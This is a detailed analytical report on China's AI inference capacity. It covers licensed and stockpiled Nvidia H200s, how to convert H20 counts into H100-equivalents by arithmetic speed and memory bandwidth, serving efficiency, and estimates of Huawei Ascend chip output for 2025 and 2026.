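The US government's conditions mainly limit who can buy the chips and how many. The government approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, and reportedly allowed each to buy up to 100,000 chips. The maximum would therefore be about a million, which is reasonably consistent with the 879,000 licensed.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also has to approve each purchase, and regulators have suggested Hong Kong to companies as a location for chips that must stay off the mainland. A buyer with US permission for 100,000 chips might therefore bring about 10,000 into the mainland, the size of the deliveries so far, and have to install the other 90,000 elsewhere.

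Chips in Hong Kong could in principle answer requests from the mainland, because sending text over a network takes far less time than generating it. Electricity is the main obstacle. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 90,000 chips need more than 110 megawatts before cooling, enough to fill a large data centre complex. The whole stockpile would need about 750 megawatts, more than 7% of Hong Kong's peak demand of around 10 gigawatts. The city is also crowded and has little land for new data centres. The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips* warned in August that the chips would be stuck in Hong Kong without electricity.

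Buyers could look for power in other countries instead, but the November rule requires a US licence for chips going into large foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Chinese companies also need US permission to move chips out of Hong Kong. Because Beijing also prefers to keep the chips off the mainland, buyers have few places to run them.

Beijing has also tried to control how companies use the chips it admits. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and the companies were to use Chinese processors first for inference. An analyst who counts every imported H200 as inference capacity is therefore assuming that companies will ignore this instruction, which they might do in part. The same chip can train a model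 and later serve it, and officials would find it hard to monitor each server. Using H200s for training may also free older Nvidia chips for inference.

Prices on the mainland suggest that companies badly want H200s. By the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of them, roughly three times the price a year earlier. These were quotes from an unofficial market and may not have led to sales. In one completed purchase, however, a university agreed in October to pay 437,350 yuan (about $66,000) each for two H200 cards, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is more than twice the average price Nvidia receives for a Hopper chip. Rents for Hopper chips rose elsewhere too, so worldwide demand explains part of the increase. Still, companies would hardly pay such prices if hundreds of thousands of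 H200s had entered the mainland. Nvidia blamed weak H20 sales partly on competition, whereas the H200 had plenty of willing buyers who lacked permission.

### What the stockpile would add

If the 600,000 stored H200s reached working data centres, they would substantially raise the estimate of China's capacity. At 4.8 terabytes a second each, they would provide 2.9 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about half of the roughly 6.0 million provided by the 1.5 million H20s.

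It would add even more arithmetic speed, with 600,000 H100e compared to about 224,000 for all the H20s. The next table shows the same comparison for other numbers of H200s.

| H200s running in China | Total memory bandwidth (million TB/s) | Compared with all H20s, by bandwidth | Compared with all H20s, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (near the deliveries reported by November) | 0.24 | 4% | 22% |
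| 200,000 (upper end of Beijing's reported approvals) | 0.96 | 16% | 89% |
| 600,000 (the Hong Kong stockpile) | 2.9 | 48% | 2.7 times |
| 890,000 (Grunewald's cap) | 4.3 | 71% | 4.0 times |

The first row is the best guide to late 2026. It may be too high for inference, since some of those chips will be used for training and others may not yet be installed in servers. The second row is plausible if Nvidia resumes sales and Beijing approves as many chips as The Information reported. The third would require Beijing to change its policy, Nvidia to change its mind, and enough electricity where the chips are installed. An estimate of current capacity should count the stockpile as zero.

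A much larger order for a weaker Nvidia card may matter more. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards that comply with the US limits. At list price they would cost over $35 billion, or about $11,700 each, close to the price of an H20. Three million cards would be twice the number of H20s in China, although each RTX Pro 5500 is less powerful than an H200. But these are orders, and the same three companies probably received only about 30% of the H20s they sought in early 2025 before Washington intervened. A compliant card doesn't need a US licence unless the rules change again, but Beijing could still discourage companies from buying it, as it did with the H20.

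## Converting chip counts into serving capacity

The 1.5 million H20s in China are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth, because an H20 has 0.15 times an H100's arithmetic speed but 1.2 times its bandwidth. The choice of measure therefore changes the estimate about eightfold, whereas the uncertainty about how many H20s Nvidia sold changes it by less than a factor of two.

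Published descriptions of the H20 differ widely. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, which translates a Chinese industry report, puts the chip's performance at a tenth of the H100's, though "more than enough for inference". IFP told the US government that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. McGuire compares countries only by how much arithmetic their chips can do, and calls total computing power the best single metric of how much AI hardware a country can produce. This measure suits training better than inference, where the right ratio between two chips depends mostly on how many requests a chip handles at once.

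### How the number of requests changes the ratio

A chip can read parameters and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed. Engineers plot this limit on a "roofline" graph, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a slope set by bandwidth and a flat ceiling set by peak arithmetic speed. The slope meets the ceiling where the number of operations per byte read equals the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth. That number is 74 for the H20 (296 trillion operations per second divided by 4.0 trillion bytes per second) and 591 for the H100 (1,979 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second).

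With 8-bit weights, each parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per request, a multiplication and an addition. A batch of B requests shares one reading of the parameter, so it needs 2B operations per byte. The H20 can do 74 operations for each byte it reads and the H100 can do 591, which gives the limits mentioned earlier of 37 requests for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. Bandwidth limits the chip when batches are smaller than this, and arithmetic limits it when they are larger.

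The limits of 37 and 295 are the same for 8-bit and 16-bit weights. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives B operations per byte for 16-bit weights, half as many as for 8-bit weights, because each parameter takes up two bytes instead of one. But both chips also calculate half as fast at 16 bits, which cancels out the difference.

The table applies this to a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. It counts only the parameters, and all the speeds are theoretical maximums.

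| Requests at once | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) | H20 compared with H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 | 1.19 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 | 1.19 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 | 0.15 |

The H20's throughput stops rising above 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100's keeps rising until 295. The two chips are equally fast at about 44 requests. On a busy server, an H20 can therefore deliver anywhere from 0.15 to 1.2 times the throughput of an H100.

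Chips don't reach these ceilings in practice, partly because a small batch doesn't provide enough work to use a large chip fully. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports that with a batch of 32 requests, much of an H100 stayed idle and its speed fell well below the peak.

Memory size also matters, and neither unit includes it. A 70-gigabyte model leaves 26 gigabytes free for key-value caches on an H20 but only 10 on an H100, so a single H100 could never hold 300 long conversations. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 1.43 times its bandwidth. In SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, an H200 produced 79% more tokens than an H100 when each user received 38 tokens a second, and 115% more at 58 tokens a second. Both gains are larger than the difference in bandwidth, most likely because the H200 has 141 gigabytes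 of memory and the H100 has 80. For this model, a licensed H200 has about the serving capacity of two H100s, although it counts as one in the standard unit.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The limits of 37 and 295 requests are for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many leading Chinese models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Different requests use different experts, so chips processing a large batch still have to read nearly all the parameters, but they do arithmetic with only a small share of them for each token.

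Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches before arithmetic becomes the limit, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. The blog post *MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads* gives the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token. With a dense model, a batch of 156 requests would reach the arithmetic limit of an A100. With Mixtral, each expert receives an average of only 39 of those requests, so the expert layers run at 25% of the chip's peak speed.

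The effect is much stronger in DeepSeek V3, which according to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters for each token. The chips read 19 times as many parameters as each token uses, so the number of requests needed to reach the arithmetic limit rises 19-fold, to about 700 for H20s and 5,600 for H100s. The chips that hold one copy of the model share these requests, so if 16 H20s hold a copy, each needs about 44.

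Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, runs its H20s in almost exactly this way. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its setup for serving DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as V3. Ant uses 16 H20s to generate the answers, with up to 48 requests on each chip. Zhang and colleagues found that large batches did run into the arithmetic limit.

One of Ant's experiments shows this change. It used speculative decoding, in which a cheap method drafts the next few tokens and the full model checks them all together. Checking requires extra arithmetic but no extra reading of parameters. With one request per chip, longer drafts raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second because the chip had unused arithmetic capacity, but with 32 requests per chip, they lowered it from 675 to 554.

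H100s need far more users to reach the same point. Yuan and Long (*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, 2026) say that GPUs typically use less than a tenth of their arithmetic capacity while generating answers. They find that operators can use the rest only in clusters of 96 to 320 chips with thousands of simultaneous users. Yuan and Long are promoting a chip with less arithmetic capacity and more memory, so they have a reason to stress the waste, but their description fits the estimate of 5,600 requests.

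Only a large operator can use most of an H100's advantage over an H20. A small company with a few hundred users gets about as much from either chip.

### Long conversations

Long conversations need more memory bandwidth, because the chip must read a request's whole key-value cache to generate each new token. Every request has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache read per token.

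Whether bandwidth or arithmetic limits speed depends on the model's attention, the step that relates each new token to the text so far. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper on a Chinese model, compares designs by how many operations they need for each byte of cache. Alibaba's Qwen3 needs 32, well under the 74 an H20 can perform for each byte it reads, so bandwidth is the limit. DeepSeek-V3 needs 512 because it compresses the cache and does extra arithmetic each time it reads the cache, so arithmetic is the limit on an H20. Neither number changes with conversation length or batch size. For attention alone, an H20 is therefore 1.2 times as fast as an H100 with Qwen3, but only about 0.17 times as fast with DeepSeek-V3.

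Model designers can adapt to the chips they have. Step-3's attention needs 128 operations per byte, so it suits the A800 (156) and Huawei's Ascend 910B (175) better than DeepSeek's attention does. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) converted a DeepSeek model so that it could use a larger cache with less arithmetic. The change raised output by 22% to 35% on eight H20s of a later version, which each have 141 gigabytes of memory and 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The converted model scored almost the same on eight standard tests but became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

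In very long conversations, running out of memory reduces a chip's output more than slower reading does. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports results for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters running on the 141-gigabyte H20. With four requests per chip, output fell only from 236 tokens a second to 177 when the text grew from about 4,000 tokens to a million. But at 4,000 tokens the chip had room for 32 requests and produced 703 tokens a second. At a million it had room for only four, so its total output was about a quarter as high.

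### Separate machines for reading and writing

Large operators now usually run prefill and decode on separate machines. Arithmetic throughput limits prefill on every chip in this comparison, so on paper an H20 has only 0.15 times the prefill capacity of an H100.

An operator with several kinds of chip could run each stage on the chip that suits it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes running prefill on chips with strong arithmetic and decode on chips with high bandwidth, even in different data centres. The main obstacle is sending the key-value cache from the prefill machine to the decode machine fast enough to avoid delaying the answer, though newer models have much smaller caches. In China, H800s or H200s could run prefill while H20s run decode. Such a mixed fleet would have more serving capacity than the sum of its chips in either unit.

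Ant's practice is simpler because it uses H20s for both stages. In the 2025 system, two eight-chip servers processed prompts (prefill) for every 16 chips that generated answers (decode), so half of the H20s did prefill, the stage they handle worst. In the 2026 tests, 96-gigabyte H20s did prefill and 141-gigabyte H20s did decode.

### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

The claim comes from a 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, but the free part of the article doesn't specify the model, batch size or number format they assumed. IFP cited only that article and applied the figure to inference in general.

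The figure is so close to the bandwidth ratio that it probably describes decode with a small batch, where it is about right. For a dense model, the difference it describes holds up to 37 requests per chip and is gone by 44. The figure also excludes the time spent processing the prompt.

A later comparison under similar conditions found a smaller advantage for the H20. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips* reports that an H20 ran Llama2-13B, a small dense model, 1.1 times as fast as an H100 when each chip handled 16 requests at once. The H20 was slower at reading the prompt and faster at writing the answer, as the roofline predicts. The article gives few details of the test, so it is weak evidence for the exact figure.

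In large deployments, by contrast, the H20 achieved 33% of the H100's speed in both prefill and decode. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, Ant's eight-chip H20 servers processed 16,500 input tokens a second in prefill and 5,700 output tokens a second in decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 50,302 input and 17,373 output tokens a second for H100 servers running a model of the same design.

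The two tests don't match exactly. The H100 team spread decode over 72 chips and only simulated the effect of speculative decoding, while Ant used 16 chips, had four more months of software improvements and had to keep its response times short. The result could easily be off by a third in either direction, but it would still be far below 1.2.

It is also twice the 0.15 that peak speeds suggest for prefill. At 74 billion operations per token, Ant's H20s used about 52% of their peak arithmetic speed in prefill, while the H100s used only 24%. A chip with slower arithmetic is easier to keep fully used, so comparing peak speeds understates what an H20 can do relative to an H100.

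For a national estimate, one third of an H100 per H20 is a better conversion factor than 1.1, because the main buyers of H20s were large internet companies, which can fill big batches and often serve mixture-of-experts models. At that rate, 1.5 million H20s would do the inference work of about 500,000 H100s.

### How many tokens the H20s could process

Converting chip counts into tokens makes them easier to compare with AI use. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 74 billion operations for each token, so an H20 at its peak of 296 trillion operations a second could process 4,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 1.5 million chips could process 6 billion tokens a second, or 518 trillion a day.

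| Share of peak arithmetic speed | Tokens per day, 1.5 million H20s |
|---|---|
| 100% | 518 trillion |
| 50% | 259 trillion |
| 25% | 130 trillion |
| 10% | 52 trillion |

The calculation treats input and output tokens alike. It ignores bandwidth, memory size, the arithmetic in the attention step and the time chips spend exchanging data. It also assumes that every H20 is installed, working and used for inference. One other omission makes the estimate too low rather than too high. Operators often store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when the same text comes back, so serving those tokens takes almost no computation.

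If half of the 1.5 million H20s processed prompts and the other half generated answers, at the speeds Ant measured, they would handle about 134 trillion input tokens and 46 trillion output tokens a day. The total of 180 trillion is 35% of the peak, so the 50% row looks unrealistic for this model with Ant's 2025 software.

Tests run at full load, but real demand rises and falls. ChinaTalk assumes 55% utilisation for inference. If the chips averaged 55% of Ant's tested speed, they would process about 100 trillion tokens a day, or 19% of the peak. For the whole national fleet, ChinaTalk assumes only 20% utilisation because many chips are in reserve, in transit or not yet online, so the bottom row is also plausible.

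The total also depends on the speed users expect. Ant sells three levels of service. At the cheapest, which allows up to 70 milliseconds per token, each decode chip generated 714 tokens a second. At the fastest, which allows up to 30 milliseconds, each chip could handle only 12 requests instead of 48 and generated 423 tokens a second. If every customer wanted the fastest service, the same number of chips would produce 27 trillion output tokens instead of 46 trillion.

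Model size matters even more, since the arithmetic ceiling is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters. Switching to a model with 10 billion active parameters would multiply every row of the table by 3.7, so a figure for national capacity in tokens means little without a stated model.

### Grunewald's two totals

Erich Grunewald expected the AI chips China acquired in 2026 to equal 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in arithmetic performance, or 670,000 in bandwidth. Both totals describe the same chips, so adding them would count every chip twice. His forecast of H200 exports proved much too high for the mainland.

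The next table shows how three chips convert into B300s, using 8-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | B300s by arithmetic | B300s by bandwidth | Bandwidth count divided by arithmetic count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.50 | About 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.40–0.44 | 0.60 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.30–0.33 | 0.40 | 1.2–1.3 |

Grunewald's totals differ by a factor of 2.1, much less than the eightfold gap for the H20, because Nvidia and Huawei didn't weaken the arithmetic of the H200 and 910C as Nvidia did with the H20. But no mix of H200s and 910Cs would produce a gap of 2.1 at these rates. Either he expected China to get other chips with more bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed, or he used a higher speed for the B300. A count by arithmetic also depends on the number format, because the B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't do natively. LMSYS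 credits the B300 with 45.6 times the H20's arithmetic speed on that basis, compared with 15 to 17 times at 8 bits.

The choice of unit also changes how the new chips compare with the old ones. Measured by arithmetic throughput, the 1.5 million H20s equal 90,000 to 100,000 B300s, so the chips Grunewald expected in 2026 would have had more than three times the capacity of the H20 stock. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s equal 750,000 B300s, so the new chips would have added slightly less capacity than China already had.

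When a chip serves one user at a time, the bandwidth count is closer to measured performance. LMSYS compared the 141-gigabyte H20 with published results for the B300 and found that the B300 generated text only 1.42 times as fast, although it has 1.67 times the bandwidth. That comparison used the best speed reported for each chip, not a matched test. It is also a poor guide to a busy service, where a B300 can use much more of its arithmetic capacity.

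### How software changes the total

The number of H20s in China has hardly changed since April 2025, but they can now do more work. LMSYS reports that output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 320 to 703 tokens a second per H20, a factor of 2.2, with the same number of requests. Better speculative decoding raised it to 515 and then 592. The rest of the gain came mainly from storing the experts' parameters in 4 bits and handling the cache more efficiently. The H20 still has to calculate in 8 bits, but storing these parameters in 4 bits halves the data it reads for them.

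Improvements like these don't necessarily help China catch up, because newer American chips benefit as well. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes a fivefold gain for the same model on Nvidia's GB300 systems between April and June 2026, from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip. Part of that gain came from speculative decoding, which the April version lacked.

Operators can also get more from their chips by leaving fewer of them idle. The best-known Chinese example is Aegaeon, a system that Alibaba tested in its cloud marketplace, where customers can choose among hundreds of models. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Aegaeon* that the system cut the number of H20s needed to serve 47 models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82%.

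The saving was possible because customers rarely used these models. Each model received a request about every 27 seconds on average, but Alibaba had to keep chips ready for it constantly. Sharing chips between models is hard because each answer takes a long time to generate. If M models each receive λ requests a second and an answer takes T seconds, the expected number of models busy at any moment is M × (1 − e^(−λT)). With 0.037 requests a second and answers that take 16.8 seconds, nearly half the models are busy at once. A system that finishes each answer before switching models can therefore fit only about two models on each chip.

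Alibaba's Aegaeon switches a chip between models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model after a few tokens, moves that model's cache out of the chip's memory, loads another model, and returns to the first before the user notices a delay. Aegaeon cuts the time lost in switching by 97%, to less than a second, and served up to seven models per chip in tests.

Over 70 hours of real use, average utilisation rose to 48%, from between 13% and 34% on the chips Alibaba had measured before. Higher utilisation doesn't fully explain the reduction in chips, since 213 chips at 48% are busy for less total time than 1,192 chips at 13%. Larger batches may account for some of the difference, because requests that wait for their model to return to a chip can then run together.

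The 82% saving applies only to chips serving seldom-used models, which took up 17.7% of the roughly 30,000 GPUs in Alibaba's marketplace and received 1.35% of the requests. Multiplying all 1.5 million of China's H20s by the corresponding factor of 5.6 (1,192 divided by 213) would therefore overstate their capacity, making them equivalent to 8.4 million. In Alibaba's marketplace, the saving would free about 14.5% of all the chips, enough to handle about 17% more work. If every H20 in China belonged to a similar fleet, the gain would be equivalent to about 250,000 extra chips. It is probably smaller, because a company that serves most of its users with one or two popular models has few idle chips of this kind to share.

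## Estimates of Huawei and other Chinese chip output

The stock of legally shipped chips in China has barely grown since April 2025, so most new serving capacity there has to come from Chinese chipmakers or from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, by far the largest Chinese maker, will produce 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, about as many as there are H20s in China. Together, those Ascend chips would have less than 4% of the arithmetic speed of all the chips Nvidia ships worldwide that year.

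Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes, so analysts count the parts that go into them and work out how many those parts allow.

### From parts to finished chips

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contains two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A chip factory prints the dies on wafers, and a packaging plant joins them to the memory.

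A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, but many of them are defective. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies, or yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die in square millimetres. Large dies therefore have much lower yields than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only about 18% of 910C dies would work.

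Packaging ruins some chips, along with the good dies and memory inside them. Each 910C uses two dies and eight HBM stacks, so the number of finished chips is the smaller of good dies divided by two and HBM stacks divided by eight, multiplied by the packaging yield.

Suppose SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, sets aside 10,000 wafers a month for the 910C, and Huawei can get 2 million HBM stacks in the year. The year's wafers would hold 9.6 million dies, of which 1.7 million would work.

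| Part | Supply in a year | Needed per 910C | Chips this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 1.7 million | 2 | 850,000 |
| HBM stacks | 2 million | 8 | 250,000 |
| Finished chips, at 80% packaging yield | | | 200,000 |

In this example, the memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make. Doubling the number of wafers would add no chips, and Huawei would need 6.8 million memory stacks to use every good die.

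Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) described roughly this situation in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis in September 2025. They expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and thought that at most 20,000 of those would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably meant millions a year, since 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. They concluded that HBM had become the bottleneck.

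JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, new factory capacity adds little to SMIC's chip output in the year it opens.

### The dispute over 2025

Estimates of Chinese chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire cites the two lowest estimates in the table, which date from around mid-2025.

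| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips that China would make |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's planned production |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends, including those with foreign parts |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, including those with foreign parts |

Foreign parts could account for the whole gap. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. They count 653,000 two-die 910Cs and about 152,000 older, single-die 910Bs for 2025, and 507,000 Ascends, mostly 910Bs, for 2024. These chips needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed, so the TSMC dies alone would have been enough for both years' production.

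The memory was foreign too. Chinese companies had acquired 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the December 2024 announcement of US controls on HBM and their enforcement. In 2025, almost no Chinese AI chips had both Chinese dies and Chinese HBM.

But the two sides may also disagree about SMIC's output. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, and rejected the figure of 200,000 as far too low. McGuire, however, suspects that TSMC made most or even all of the Ascend 910 dies. If he is right, 200,000 could be a fair or even generous estimate of what Chinese factories contributed.

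However, 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a count of all Ascend chips. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025 alone, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Revenue also suggests a higher count. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 income from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That would be $37,500 per chip if Huawei sold 200,000, well above the $25,000 Nvidia gets for an average Hopper, but about $9,300 per chip if it sold 805,000.

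The larger count, which includes chips with Taiwanese dies, is the right one for estimating serving capacity, because those chips can process as many requests as chips with Chinese dies. The smaller count is more useful for predicting how many chips Huawei can make once its foreign parts run out.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis reach nearly identical totals, but both rely on the same figure of 13 million imported HBM stacks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That doesn't match SemiAnalysis's own post, but it resembles the post's forecast of how many chips Chinese HBM alone would allow in 2026. McGuire therefore treats 800,000 chips as an aggressive assumption, although it was SemiAnalysis's central estimate.

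### How much memory Huawei has in 2026

Huawei began 2026 with some of its imported HBM left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 it had used some of them to make about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight each. Those chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and at a packaging yield of 80% Huawei would have used 7.6 million to make them. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 910Cs, or 280,000 after packaging losses.

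New supply depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and forecasts of its 2026 HBM output differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Grunewald's median forecast was 7 million, enough for 875,000 before packaging losses.

Timing may explain much of this difference. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate only in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of the number of Ascends with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

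The model's inputs imply a figure for CXMT's output of HBM stacks. The model includes 240,000 Ascends that use Chinese HBM, with four stacks each. At an 80% packaging yield, they need 1.2 million stacks. Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's output in the model, plus all the output of XMC, a smaller maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. CXMT's usable output for the year would then be about 1.4 million stacks. Without the two timing assumptions, it would be 5.6 million, much closer to Grunewald's figure.

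Even Grunewald expected Ascends to supply only about a quarter of the 320,000 B300-equivalents that China would acquire in 2026. That is about 80,000 B300s, or some 250,000 910Cs at the conversion rates used earlier. He may have expected other companies to take much of the memory or factories to waste it, or he may have assumed the B300 was faster than those rates imply.

The number of chips that a given supply of memory stacks can support also depends on the chip design. The 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, while the cheaper version of Huawei's new 950DT uses four 24-gigabyte stacks. Two million stacks of the right kind would be enough for 250,000 910Cs or 500,000 950DTs, before packaging losses.

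### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI matches each source of memory to the Ascend chip that can use it and adds up the results. The table gives its median chip counts. The last two columns show those counts multiplied by each chip's peak speed and bandwidth.

| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e | Total bandwidth (million TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 1.2 |
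| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 | 1.4 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 1.0 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 | 3.9 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100e, which differs slightly because of rounding. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e, 26 times as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

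In SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. But they were wrong to dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for serving large models at scale. Huawei has since used it, and Epoch AI now expects it in half of the company's chips.

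The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's total, and this half depends least on counting parts. The figure of 750,000 is Huawei's reported target for the chip, and Tom's Hardware expected most shipments only in the second half of the year. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This agreement is a weak check on the estimate, because half the total comes from one of Huawei's own reported plans. The estimate of smuggled memory is more speculative still. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

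IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. This is possible, since the 950PR was only ramping up in the first half and the 950DT had not yet arrived.

Huawei's revenue projection of $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received, casts some doubt on the figure of 1.5 million chips. It would mean $8,000 per chip, less than in 2025, even though Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR's price has risen by about 20% and Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT. Huawei may have been planning to sell fewer chips, or to keep many for its own cloud.

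Supply still appears to have been short in the autumn. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't keep up with demand. The first computing cluster built on the 950DT began operating only in mid-November, according to *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (ServerNews, 2026). The cluster is meant for customers abroad and cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), enough for at most 7,500 chips at $20,000 each. Huawei could still produce 320,000 950DTs by the end of December, but few of them would be running inference in China by then.

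In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile of imported memory also runs out in 2026. The 910C provides more than a third of that year's H100e, so Huawei will need a lot of new memory just to maintain its output in 2027.

### Why the 950PR suits prefill

The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the 910C. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes and reads it at 4 terabytes a second. Both can perform up to about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or twice as many 4-bit operations.

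The next table applies these figures to the 70-billion-parameter model used earlier, at 8 bits and peak speed.

| Chip | Time to read a 10,000-token prompt | Tokens written per second for one user | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR | 1.4 seconds | 23 | 625 |
| Huawei 950DT | 1.4 seconds | 57 | 250 |
| Nvidia H20 | 4.7 seconds | 57 | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.7 seconds | 48 | 591 |

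The 950PR is more than three times as fast as an H20 in prefill, where its slow memory hardly matters, but less than half as fast in decode for a single user. It could overtake the H20 in decode at about 92 simultaneous requests, well past the point where arithmetic speed limits the H20. That would require short conversations, because each one adds a key-value cache that the 950PR has to read at 1.6 terabytes a second.

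Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed the 950PR around the memory it could get. At the start of 2026, CXMT was making very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR, which is cheaper and slower. Using LPDDR in the 950PR would let Huawei save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which does the decoding. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows its memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Nvidia sells a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000, with the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth.

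The 950 has less arithmetic speed than the 910C because its dies are smaller, about 400 square millimetres instead of 665. McGuire reads the decline as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Huawei might accept it to get more good dies from each wafer. Under the yield formula, at the defect density in the phone-chip example, yield would rise from 18% to 35%. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would give about three and a half times as many good ones.

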